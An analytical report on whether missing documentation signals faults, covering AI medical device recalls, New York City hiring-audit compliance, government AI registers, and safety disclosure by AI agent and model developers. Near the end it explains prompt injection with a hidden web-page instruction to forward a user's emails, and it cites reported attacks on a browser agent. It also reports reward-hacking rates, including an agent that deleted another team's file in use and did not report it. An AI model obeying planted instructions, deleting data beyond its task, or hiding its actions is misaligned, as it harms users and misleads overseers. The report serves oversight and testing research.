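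The researchers also checked two sources for signs of trouble after clearance. One was MAUDE, FDA's database of incident reports from manufacturers, health professionals and others. The other was a surveillance tool that collects field safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrective action, from the websites of regulators in 18 European countries. Devices flagged only by the European tool had a hazard ratio of 4.28, with a credible interval from 1.01 to 13.10. The interval barely excludes 1, and it is wide because there were only 25 such devices, seven of which were recalled. Devices flagged by both sources had a hazard ratio of 2.77, with an interval from 0.87 to 14.28, which includes 1.

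Devices that combine software with hardware had 4.45 times the recall hazard of software alone, with an interval from 1.92 to 10.66. This was the largest ratio in the model, larger than any for evidence or incidents.

### How many recalls a tester would have caught

A calculation can convert the two ratios for missing evidence into capture rates. It assumes that makers will recall 6.3% of 950 devices, as in Lee's data, and that half of the 950 have no reported evidence (the share is 44% in Windecker's data). The calculation is rough because both teams adjusted their ratios for other factors.

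With an odds ratio of 2.8, about 9% of the devices without evidence and 3.5% of the rest would be recalled. A tester who examined all 475 devices without evidence would cover about 43 of the 60 that makers later recall, or 72%. Choosing 475 devices at random would cover 50%. With Ren's ratio of 1.39, the devices without evidence would include about 35 of the 60, or 58%. That share would be 46% at the bottom of Ren's interval, slightly worse than choosing at random, and 78% at the top.

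Few testers can run 475 tests. A tester who can run only 30 and picks devices from the undocumented half would, on average, include between two and three that are later recalled, if Lee's ratio is right. Picking at random from all the devices would include about two.

The raw counts are available for Ren's 903 devices, so no approximation is needed. The table treats each fact about a device as a signal and shows what a tester would have found by testing every device for which that fact was true.

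| Signal | Devices picked | Later or already recalled | Hit rate | Capture rate | Capture rate by lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clinical study reported | 398 | 30 | 7.5% | 70% | 44% |
| of these, maker said there was none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% | 40% | 24% |
| of these, maker didn't say | 180 | 13 | 7.2% | 30% | 20% |
| Hardware as well as software | 239 | 29 | 12.1% | 67% | 26% |
| Incident report or safety notice | 77 | 21 | 27.3% | 49% | 9% |

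Makers recalled only 2.6% of the devices that had a reported study. Fewer than one in a thousand random draws of 398 devices would contain 30 or more of the 43 recalled ones. The true probability is somewhat higher, because a single fault can lead a company to recall several related products. For example, Lin and colleagues' list of recall reasons includes two pairs of devices with identical mechanical faults.

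Makers who said they had no study and makers who didn't say whether they had one had recall rates less than a percentage point apart, so a tester could reasonably have treated the two groups alike.

The raw counts give an odds ratio of 3.1 for all devices without a reported study, close to Lee's 2.8 and far from Ren's 1.39. Three features of Ren's model could explain the gap. First, it adjusts for whether a device includes hardware. If devices with hardware are also less likely to have a clinical study, some of the apparent effect of missing evidence is due to the hardware. Second, it adjusts for incident reports. Poor testing may lead to incident reports and then a recall, in which case this adjustment removes part of the effect that a tester wants to use. Finally, the model shrinks weak effects towards zero. This is a sensible precaution with more than 30 candidate factors and only 43 recalls,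 but it tends to make a modest effect look smaller.

The raw figures are probably the better guide for someone choosing devices soon after clearance, when no incident reports are available. Missing evidence is likely to be less useful to a tester who already favours devices with hardware.

### Incident reports as a signal

In the table, incident reports and safety notices appear to predict recalls far better than missing evidence does. A tester with 77 tests would have reached 21 recalled devices by following the reports and notices, about six by choosing devices without a study, and about four by choosing at random. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 691 devices. Makers had recalled 14 of the 36 devices with adverse event reports (39%), but only 26 of the other 655 (4%).

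These figures almost certainly overstate how well the signal predicts recalls. Ren and colleagues counted every report and notice published through August 2024, whether or not it came before the recall, and a recall can itself prompt users to report problems. The European notices are even harder to separate from recalls, since a manufacturer that corrects a fault worldwide may issue a safety notice in Germany and a recall in the United States for the same fault. A tester who waited for the notice would then learn of a fault the manufacturer had already found. A fair comparison would use the date of each report to count only those available on the day the tester had to choose.

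Incident reports also take time to appear, because somebody has to use the device first, whereas a summary is available from about a month after clearance. In Lee's data, 43.4% of recall events came in the first year, so for a time missing evidence may be one of the few signals a tester has.

### Recalls as a measure of faults

All of these hit rates count recalls, which happen only after someone notices a problem and the company investigates it and decides that it needs correcting. A careless maker with few customers can therefore sell a bad device for years without recalling it. Both studies count such devices as sound, although a tester would particularly want to find them.

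Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 91.8% of recall events and 98.7% of recalled units. This result is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But large companies also tend to have more devices in use, more customers to complain and more staff to handle complaints, so they may recall more readily when something goes wrong. Some also make scanners and other equipment with many parts that can fail, and the study didn't adjust for hardware. A tester who concentrated on public companies would have covered most recalls but might still have missed the worst devices.

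Many recalls have little to do with AI. Lin and colleagues list causes such as low battery life, a cracked probe handle and lubricating grease that caused artefacts in head scans. Software caused 75% of the recalls they counted, but the examples are often ordinary bugs, such as a system starting slowly or displaying another patient's images. Lee and colleagues attribute 109 of their 182 recall events to diagnostic or measurement errors, which seem closer to what an AI tester looks for. But a diagnostic error can also have a chemical cause, such as the faulty reagent packs on Lin's list that produced false negatives. Running test images through the software would reveal none of these faults except perhaps some of the bugs.

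Short follow-up may exaggerate the effect of missing evidence. In Lee's data, makers had recalled about 3.4% of devices after one year, 6.5% after three and 8.2% after five, so recent devices look safer than they will turn out to be. Lin and colleagues found that recent devices' summaries were also more likely to include some details of their studies. For example, 52% of devices cleared from 2021 on had summaries that reported whether the data were retrospective or prospective, compared with 39% of earlier devices. If better-documented devices have had less time to be recalled, documentation will seem to protect them. Lee's adjustment for age was coarse, with one category for 2020 to 2024 and another for all earlier years. Ren's method deals with the problem more directly, which is a reason to take the lower estimate seriously.

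The two teams had different counts of recalled devices. Lee and colleagues found 60 among 950 devices in November 2024, while the dataset that Ren and colleagues used had 43 among 903 at the end of August. The extra three months and 47 devices are unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the teams probably matched recalls to devices differently.

Studies of other medical devices also show that more evidence doesn't always go with fewer recalls. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, a stricter procedure than 510(k) clearance. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, found that approved devices had 2.74 times the recall hazard of cleared ones, and estimated that makers recall 32% of approved devices within nine years, against 12.6% of cleared ones. This is probably because regulators demand more evidence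 for riskier devices. Comparing devices of similar risk avoids this problem, but even then evidence may not predict recalls well. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research on high-risk therapeutic devices that found no major consistent association between premarket clinical evidence and serious recalls. Nearly all the AI devices in Lee's and Ren's data went through 510(k) clearance, so differences between the two procedures can't explain much of their results, but differences in risk among cleared devices could.

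### The predicate's record

The information a 510(k) summary does include can also help predict recalls. The summary names the predicate, and anyone can look up whether that device has a history of recalls. MedTech Dive reported on two studies of predicates' recalls. In one, devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were significantly more likely to be recalled themselves. In the other, a Class I recall of the predicate raised the new device's risk of a Class I recall 6.4 times.

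A tester could apply this check to almost any recent AI device. Almarie and colleagues found an identifiable predicate for 155 of the 159 devices that FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2024. But the predicates had typically been on the market for only about two years, so many had had little time to build up a record. About a third of the predicates weren't AI devices, and a recall of an older scanner for a mechanical fault may have no bearing on the software that a newer company compares with it.

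## New York City's hiring algorithms: checking employers by what they publish

Testers of AI medical devices can start from the FDA's list of them. No such list exists for the software that employers use to screen job applicants, so New York City makes employers disclose their own tools. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit and post a summary of the results on their websites. Researchers have since counted the posted audits and examined their quality, and state auditors have checked how well the city enforces the law.

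### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, who must test whether a tool disadvantages people of any sex, race or ethnicity. The law covers tools that screen candidates for jobs or employees for promotion, but not ordinary software such as spreadsheets and junk email filters.

A tool must also strongly influence the decision. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer that scores every applicant by machine can therefore stay outside the law by giving the score no more weight than the interview, while another employer using the same software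 may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median.

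Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by posting it. Other laws determine whether the tool is discriminatory. Employers must also notify applicants that they use such a tool. The penalty for violations is between $500 and $1,500 a day.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers about four months after enforcement began. For the study, 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Eighteen employers (5%) had posted an audit, 13 (3%) had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 (also 5%) had posted an audit.

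The students will have missed some documents. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Audits could also be easy to miss, because employers put them in page footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often among other legal notices. When the researchers emailed the employers, they learned of two audits that the students had not found.

The sample probably also made the share of employers with audits look too high. The researchers drew the 391 employers at random from a larger list, to which they had added the employers whose audits they had already found that summer. The rest of the list was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops, warehouses or restaurants.

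Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, spending hundreds of hours over 18 months, and found audits from about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They cite an industry report that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. The gap between these figures doesn't measure how many companies broke the law, because much of that software may have too little influence on hiring decisions for the law to cover it.

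### What a missing audit means

An employer may have posted no audit because it has no automated hiring tool, because it has judged its tool out of scope, or because it is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell which. They list seven explanations in all, including that the employer has never heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor, or commissioned an audit and kept it private. Researchers can count the employers that have posted audits, but they can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers should have done so.

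Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers had begun to avoid the tools. Even a posted audit doesn't prove that the law applies, since one employer published its audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered.

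Withheld audits are the biggest problem for a tester, and there is some evidence that employers withhold them. Nearly all of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. Yet people in the auditing industry, interviewed for a companion study, said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditing firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Wright and colleagues accept that their data cannot prove that employers suppress bad results.

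Employers have a motive not to post a low ratio, since posting it satisfies Local Law 144 but gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. At $1,500 a day, the fine for a single violation comes to $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. The federal risk has probably fallen since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes. But in December 2025, New York State wrote liability for unequal outcomes into its human rights law. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* says that state courts already largely accepted such claims, but that there may now be more of them.

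If employers with bad results tend not to post them, a tester who starts from the posted audits is choosing among the better tools. But many of the employers that haven't posted an audit may have no tool to test. Nobody knows how common such innocent explanations are in New York, so a tester can't tell how suspicious a missing audit is.

### What the posted audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 audit reports published up to early November 2024. Some reports covered several tools or jobs, so the total was 116 audits. In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a single audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough for the audit to count towards the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by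 sex alone.

The ratios are often a poor measure of how an employer's tool treats its applicants, although a low ratio could be a convenient signal because it divides the audits almost in half. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues thought it likely that the audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington included results from the same underlying analyses. Employers also set different cut-off scores, so the same tool can have different effects at two companies.

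When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead, as they did in 16% of the reports. In some of these audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will be roughly equal across large groups, no matter how biased the tool is.

Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose the example of 100 men and 100 women also included 25 applicants who had not stated their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected 40 of 125 women, a rate of 0.32. If it selected them all, the rate was 65 of 125, or 0.52. With the men's rate at 0.5, the impact ratio for women could be from 0.64 to 1.04, although the audit would report 0.8.

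Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

Using the median for scoring tools can also hide a disparity. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, so the audit shows no difference. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

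Many audits also omit basic facts. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires that date. In 62%, they could not find which job the employer used the tool for. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has changed.

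Gerchick and colleagues conclude that the audits do not adequately evaluate potential bias. They recommend, among other things, that future laws require employers to submit audits to a public repository and keep earlier versions available. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also discuss data reliability and the impact ratio among the framework's limitations, although their company sells software for producing these audits. None of these researchers report independent tests of the hiring tools, so there is no way to calculate how often low ratios or missing facts correctly flag a problem.

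### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law over its first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

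*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, describes the review in detail. Their firm sells these audits and would probably benefit from stricter enforcement. They report that the 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) infers that the city's criteria did not cover all of the law's requirements. DCWP had a formal enforcement workbook and could ask the city's technology office for expert help, but it used neither when deciding whether the companies had complied.

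Both sides checked what companies had published, so the number of warning signs that testers find in such documents can depend heavily on their checklist. The 17 findings don't show how many of the 32 companies had a problem, because one company can account for several. They are also potential violations of a law about audits, and a company can break that law even if its hiring tool is fair.

The choice of companies limited the city's review even more than its criteria did. DCWP took the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified companies with posted audits, so an employer that used a covered tool and posted nothing could not be among them. The Comptroller's staff also searched federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission for companies that might be selling or using such tools. These sources do not depend on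 what an employer publishes, but DCWP had not routinely followed up on them.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and very few arrived. The city's website did not explain how to complain about a hiring tool. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Better call handling would solve only part of the problem, because rejected applicants can rarely tell whether an audit was required. They seldom know whether software scored them, and even if they do, they can't see how much weight the employer gave the score.

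In its reply, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But it had received few complaints and reviewed only companies that had posted audits, so it was unlikely to find such evidence even if violations were common. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints, consult the technology office and make more use of interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

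The department may have become more active since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. The commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power extends to Local Law 144, the department could find out what tools an employer uses without waiting for the employer to post an audit.

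### Public bodies that list their own AI

Governments have struggled to list even the AI systems their own agencies use, though they have more control over those agencies than over private employers. The Comptroller criticised New York City's oversight of its agencies' AI in 2023 and returned to the subject in August 2026. The city still had no complete inventory, as City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports, and relied on agencies to report their own tools. Agencies also disagreed about what counts as AI, according to Smart Cities Dive, so two agencies could use similar software and only one of them report it.

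The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may be reporting more fully or simply using more tools, and the number doesn't show how many tools are still missing from the report. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to examine agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. The law required the city to create it by June 2026, but by late August the city had announced little beyond funding for six positions.

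New York State has had similar trouble. In April 2025 the Comptroller predicted that the state's planned inventory would miss some uses of AI, partly because agencies had not been trained to identify it. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) later reported gaps in that inventory.

The Dutch government's Algorithm Register is one of the few public registers that can be compared with a fuller count. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used, were trying out or had abandoned. All 70 answered, naming 433 systems in total. The full report in Dutch, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), found only 22 of these, or 5%, in the register.

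The low figure doesn't show that organisations widely broke the rules, because not every system had to be in the register, and government policy gave organisations until the end of 2025 to add those with a significant impact. The 433 also included 167 experiments and 141 systems that organisations had stopped using. Only 120 were known to be in use. Even so, the register included at most 18% of the systems in use. In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

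The court's own count may be incomplete, since it relied on the organisations' answers and did not check them for accuracy or completeness. One organisation worried that it might be acquiring AI without knowing it, because suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary software. Such a system would be missing from both the register and the court's count.

The organisations also assigned each system to a risk category under the EU's AI Act. Of the 287 systems in use or under trial, they rated 155 as minimal risk and 30 as high risk. High-risk systems will have to meet much stricter requirements, and Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, warned that this gives organisations an incentive to choose a lower category (*AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, 2024). Three organisations had systems for comparing fingerprints, and one rated its system as minimal risk,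 another as limited and the third as high. They may have had good reason, since the category depends on how an organisation uses a system. But a tester who examined only the systems rated high risk could miss a similar system that another organisation had rated minimal.

A list of documented systems leaves out the undocumented ones, and the Dutch figures show how much this can limit a tester. If the faulty systems were spread evenly over the 433, someone who tested every system in the register and found every fault would have a capture rate of only about 5%. Testing systems drawn at random from the register would not help, because it would measure the base rate only among registered systems, not among the other 411. To estimate how many faults they are missing, testers have to draw some systems from a list that doesn't depend on what owners chose to publish. In the Netherlands, the court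 got much closer to such a list by asking every organisation directly. A tester of hiring tools in New York would have to build one from other sources, such as vendors' customer lists, discrimination cases and questions to employers that have posted nothing.

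## AI agents and foundation models: what missing safety information tells a tester

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers 30 widely used AI agents. The researchers chose the agents before looking up what each developer had published about them, so the list doesn't depend on what developers disclose about safety. They ran no tests, so the Index can't show whether the agents with gaps in their documentation are the unsafe ones. It does show that many developers leave the same gaps, which limits what a tester can learn from a gap in any one developer's documentation.

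### Thirty agents and 45 fields

The researchers began with 95 candidates that AI research tools had found on the web. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, plan its way to a broad goal, act through tools and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to be a public, general-purpose product that people could use without programming. The agent or its developer had to be prominent, for example with at least 10,000 searches or a company value of $1 billion. The 30 that qualified were 12 chat assistants, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work. Smaller or specialised agents may have different gaps in their safety information.

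Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total, from public documents, websites and demonstrations. They entered "None" if they could confirm that an agent lacked something, and "None found" if they had found no public information. A tester needs this distinction because an agent may have been tested even if its developer published nothing about it. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received only four responses with substantive comments out of the 30 they hoped for.

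They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Gaps were much more common in the eight safety fields, which cover matters such as guardrails, test results and known incidents. In those fields, 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty. The share of empty safety entries was 66% for the business platforms, 60% for the browser agents and 44% for the chat assistants.

Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on outside testing was available for 23. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although a case study in the same paper gives the number as two. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* compares these four with the 13 agents that had the most autonomy, so even in that group most developers had published no safety evaluation of the agent itself.

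Some developers of the business platforms published a good deal, but they tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, reports that an outside firm tried to break into its Breeze agents, but gives neither the method nor the results. A tester counting pages would rate such a company as fairly open, although its documents contain little about what its agents do when a task goes wrong.

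Eight agents had known security incidents or reported security concerns. One was Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Another was Manus, which tied for the fewest, with information in only one. Known incidents are one of the eight fields, so the only safety information about Manus was presumably about an incident or concern. Incidents depend partly on how many people use a product, but these cases give no sign that fully documented agents avoid them.

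### Why the model's card does not cover the agent

Nearly all of the 30 agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and the developers of those models publish long documents about them. Where an agent has no card of its own, the model's card is an incomplete substitute, because the agent also includes the software that feeds the model instructions, stores its notes, connects it to tools and determines when to ask the user for permission. A company other than the model's developer often writes that software.

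Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction for any AI that reads it to forward the user's emails to a stranger. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. A chatbot with no tools can at worst give a bad answer, but a browser agent logged in to the user's email can send the messages. Whether it does depends partly on the model and partly on whether the software keeps the user's instructions separate from the text of the page and asks the user before sending anything. A test of the model alone would not show whether these safeguards exist.

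In 2025, security researchers found weaknesses of this kind in Comet, a browser agent from the AI search company Perplexity. Some attacks used text on a malicious page to give the agent commands, and others used a web address to extract data from services the user had connected. Perplexity had published research on defences against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside test of Comet itself, which was among the most autonomous agents in the Index.

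On the business platforms, customers also shape the agent. HubSpot's customers fill in templates, choose what triggers an agent and decide whether it needs approval to act. HubSpot can't foresee every agent its customers will build, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model. Nine of the 30 agents let users choose among models from different providers, so no single model card could cover any of those nine.

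Testing the underlying models is still a sensible use of money, because there are only a few of them and a weakness in one is likely to affect many agents. A good result is less likely to carry over to the agents, because the software around a model can introduce faults that the model didn't have.

### Scoring companies for transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that make the underlying foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. Each company earned a point for each of 100 items it disclosed in enough detail, such as the top five sources for each kind of training data. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the three years of the Index, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

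Part of the fall from 58 to 40 comes from a change in the measure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced some items and raised the standard for others. Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, against 30% in 2025, and the researchers had to collect the information on six companies themselves. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

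These scores measure how much companies disclose, not how their models behave, and the researchers did not test whether the disclosures were true. A company that reports an alarming test result in full can earn the same point as one that reports a reassuring result. Many of the scored items, such as energy use and data suppliers, also have little to do with faults that a behavioural test would find.

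The scores depend heavily on what kind of business a company runs and how much effort it puts into reporting. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, whose buyers may ask for such information. Companies that wrote their own reports for the researchers scored considerably higher than those that didn't. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were all in the middle group, which averaged 36, so the Index barely separates the companies whose models an independent tester would most want to rank. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

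None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model that was trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested, so this gap gives a tester reason to distrust all 13 companies' scores, but not to distrust one company's more than another's.

### Thousands of model cards

Developers left similar gaps before agents became common. *What's documented in AI?*, the 2024 analysis of some 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, found that developers filled in the section on training most consistently and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards were sparse or missing, and downloads of those models tended to rise afterwards. The link was only moderate, but it suggests that documenting a model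 well can benefit its developer.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on the same site. Many were adapted from other models, and the researchers traced their family trees. Model cards tended to become shorter with each generation and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. This makes the presence of a section a weaker signal too, because a section that software fills in by default is no better evidence of the developer's care than a missing one.

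Other people supply some of the information that developers leave out. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers released alongside their models with 183 later evaluations, mostly by outsiders. Developers reported little about social impacts, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Academics and non-profits covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. But outsiders can't work out where training data came from, or what the developer paid the people who labelled it. In interviews, developers said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators required them.

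The interviews suggest that developers leave out safety information through neglect as well as concealment. A developer may omit a bias test because the result was bad, or because nobody asked for it. Economists have found that readers can infer a surprising amount when they know the writer's motives.

### When silence should reveal the worst

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that when a seller doesn't disclose a product's quality, buyers can infer that it is bad. Suppose a safety test gives each AI system a score from 1 to 5, with every score equally common, and each developer decides whether to publish. If buyers assume that a system without a published score is average, a 3, then developers with a 4 or a 5 gain by publishing. The remaining scores are 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so developers with a 3 now gain by publishing too. That lowers the average of the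 rest to 1.5, so developers with a 2 also publish. Only the systems with a 1 remain unpublished, and buyers can infer their score.

The argument assumes that developers know their scores, can publish them at no cost, and care what buyers conclude. It also assumes that buyers can rely on a published score, know that a silent developer has one, and are suspicious enough to follow the reasoning through.

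For AI systems, most of these assumptions are doubtful. A developer may never have run the test. Publishing a result can expose trade secrets or invite a lawsuit, and outsiders often can't check the result. Sometimes there is nothing to disclose, as with the New York employers that posted no audit because they used no hiring tool.

Dropping even one assumption changes the result a good deal. Suppose half of the developers never ran the test and can't prove it, but their systems are as good as everyone else's. If the developers who scored 1 or 2 stay silent, the silent systems average about 2.6, because most of them are untested. A developer with a 3 still gains by publishing, but one with a 2 looks better by staying silent, so disclosure stops at 3. Silence is still a bad sign, since 2.6 is below the overall average of 3, but it no longer shows that a system has the lowest score.

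Readers can also fail to draw the conclusion even when all the other assumptions hold. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, one player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who then guessed the number. The first player could not lie, and revealing the number cost nothing. The second player earned more for an accurate guess, and the first player earned more for a high guess.

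Players mostly revealed high numbers, as the theory predicts, but they often withheld low ones. Withholding worked because many guessers assumed that the hidden numbers were higher than they really were. Guessers became more suspicious when they were repeatedly told what the hidden numbers had been. Readers of model cards seldom get such feedback, but a tester can create it by spending a random share of the budget on both silent and open developers and comparing the results.

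Mandatory disclosure solves only part of the problem. In a later experiment, *Complex Disclosure* (2022), the same researchers required players to report truthfully but let them make the report as complicated as they liked. Players chose complicated reports more than half the time, and readers made systematic mistakes interpreting them. A long system card may hide a bad result better than a missing section does, because a tester can notice that a section is missing.

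### How much silence changes the odds

Whether missing safety information helps a tester choose systems depends more on how often it is missing for good systems than on how often it is missing for bad ones. Suppose 20 of 100 systems are bad, and the developers of 18 of those 20 (90%) publish nothing about safety. The table compares a market where few developers of good systems publish nothing about safety with one where most do.

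| | 20% of good systems silent | 80% of good systems silent |
|---|---|---|
| Bad systems that are silent | 18 | 18 |
| Good systems that are silent | 16 | 64 |
| Chance that a silent system is bad | 18 of 34, or 53% | 18 of 82, or 22% |
| Bad systems found in 30 tests of silent systems | about 16 | between 6 and 7 |

Testing thirty systems at random would find six bad ones on average. If few good systems lack safety information, testing those that lack it therefore more than doubles the hit rate. If most good systems lack it, this approach is hardly better than random selection, even though bad systems are just as likely to lack the information as in the first case.

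The agents in the Index are much closer to the second case. Suppose six of the 30, again 20%, have a serious fault. Even if all six were among the 25 agents without internal safety results, the hit rate for testing those 25 would be only 24%. Knowing more about developers' motives could not raise that rate, because the group is so large. In this best case, a tester could safely skip the five agents whose developers disclosed results, but the tester has no evidence that the best case is true.

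A documentation gap can be more useful to a tester when fewer developers share it. Twelve of the 30 agents had no documented bug bounty or similar programme for reporting weaknesses. If all six faulty agents were among those 12, the hit rate would be 50%. That is an upper limit, and a company can run a generous bounty programme for an unsafe agent. Still, the same reasoning helps explain why a missing clinical study worked reasonably well as a signal for medical devices, fewer than half of which lacked one.

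### Comparing disclosure with cheating rates

Replacing these invented numbers with real ones requires a test of behaviour. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, known as reward hacking. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and a model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

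The next table lists some of the cheating rates alongside the developers' positions in the Transparency Index. The figures for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also appear in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Developer | Group in the 2025 Transparency Index | Cheating rate in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Middle | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 4.1% each; Opus 5, 14.1% |
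| Google | Middle | Gemini 4 Neon, 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| OpenAI | Middle | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol, 1.1% |
| xAI | Bottom | Grok 4.7, 50.9% |

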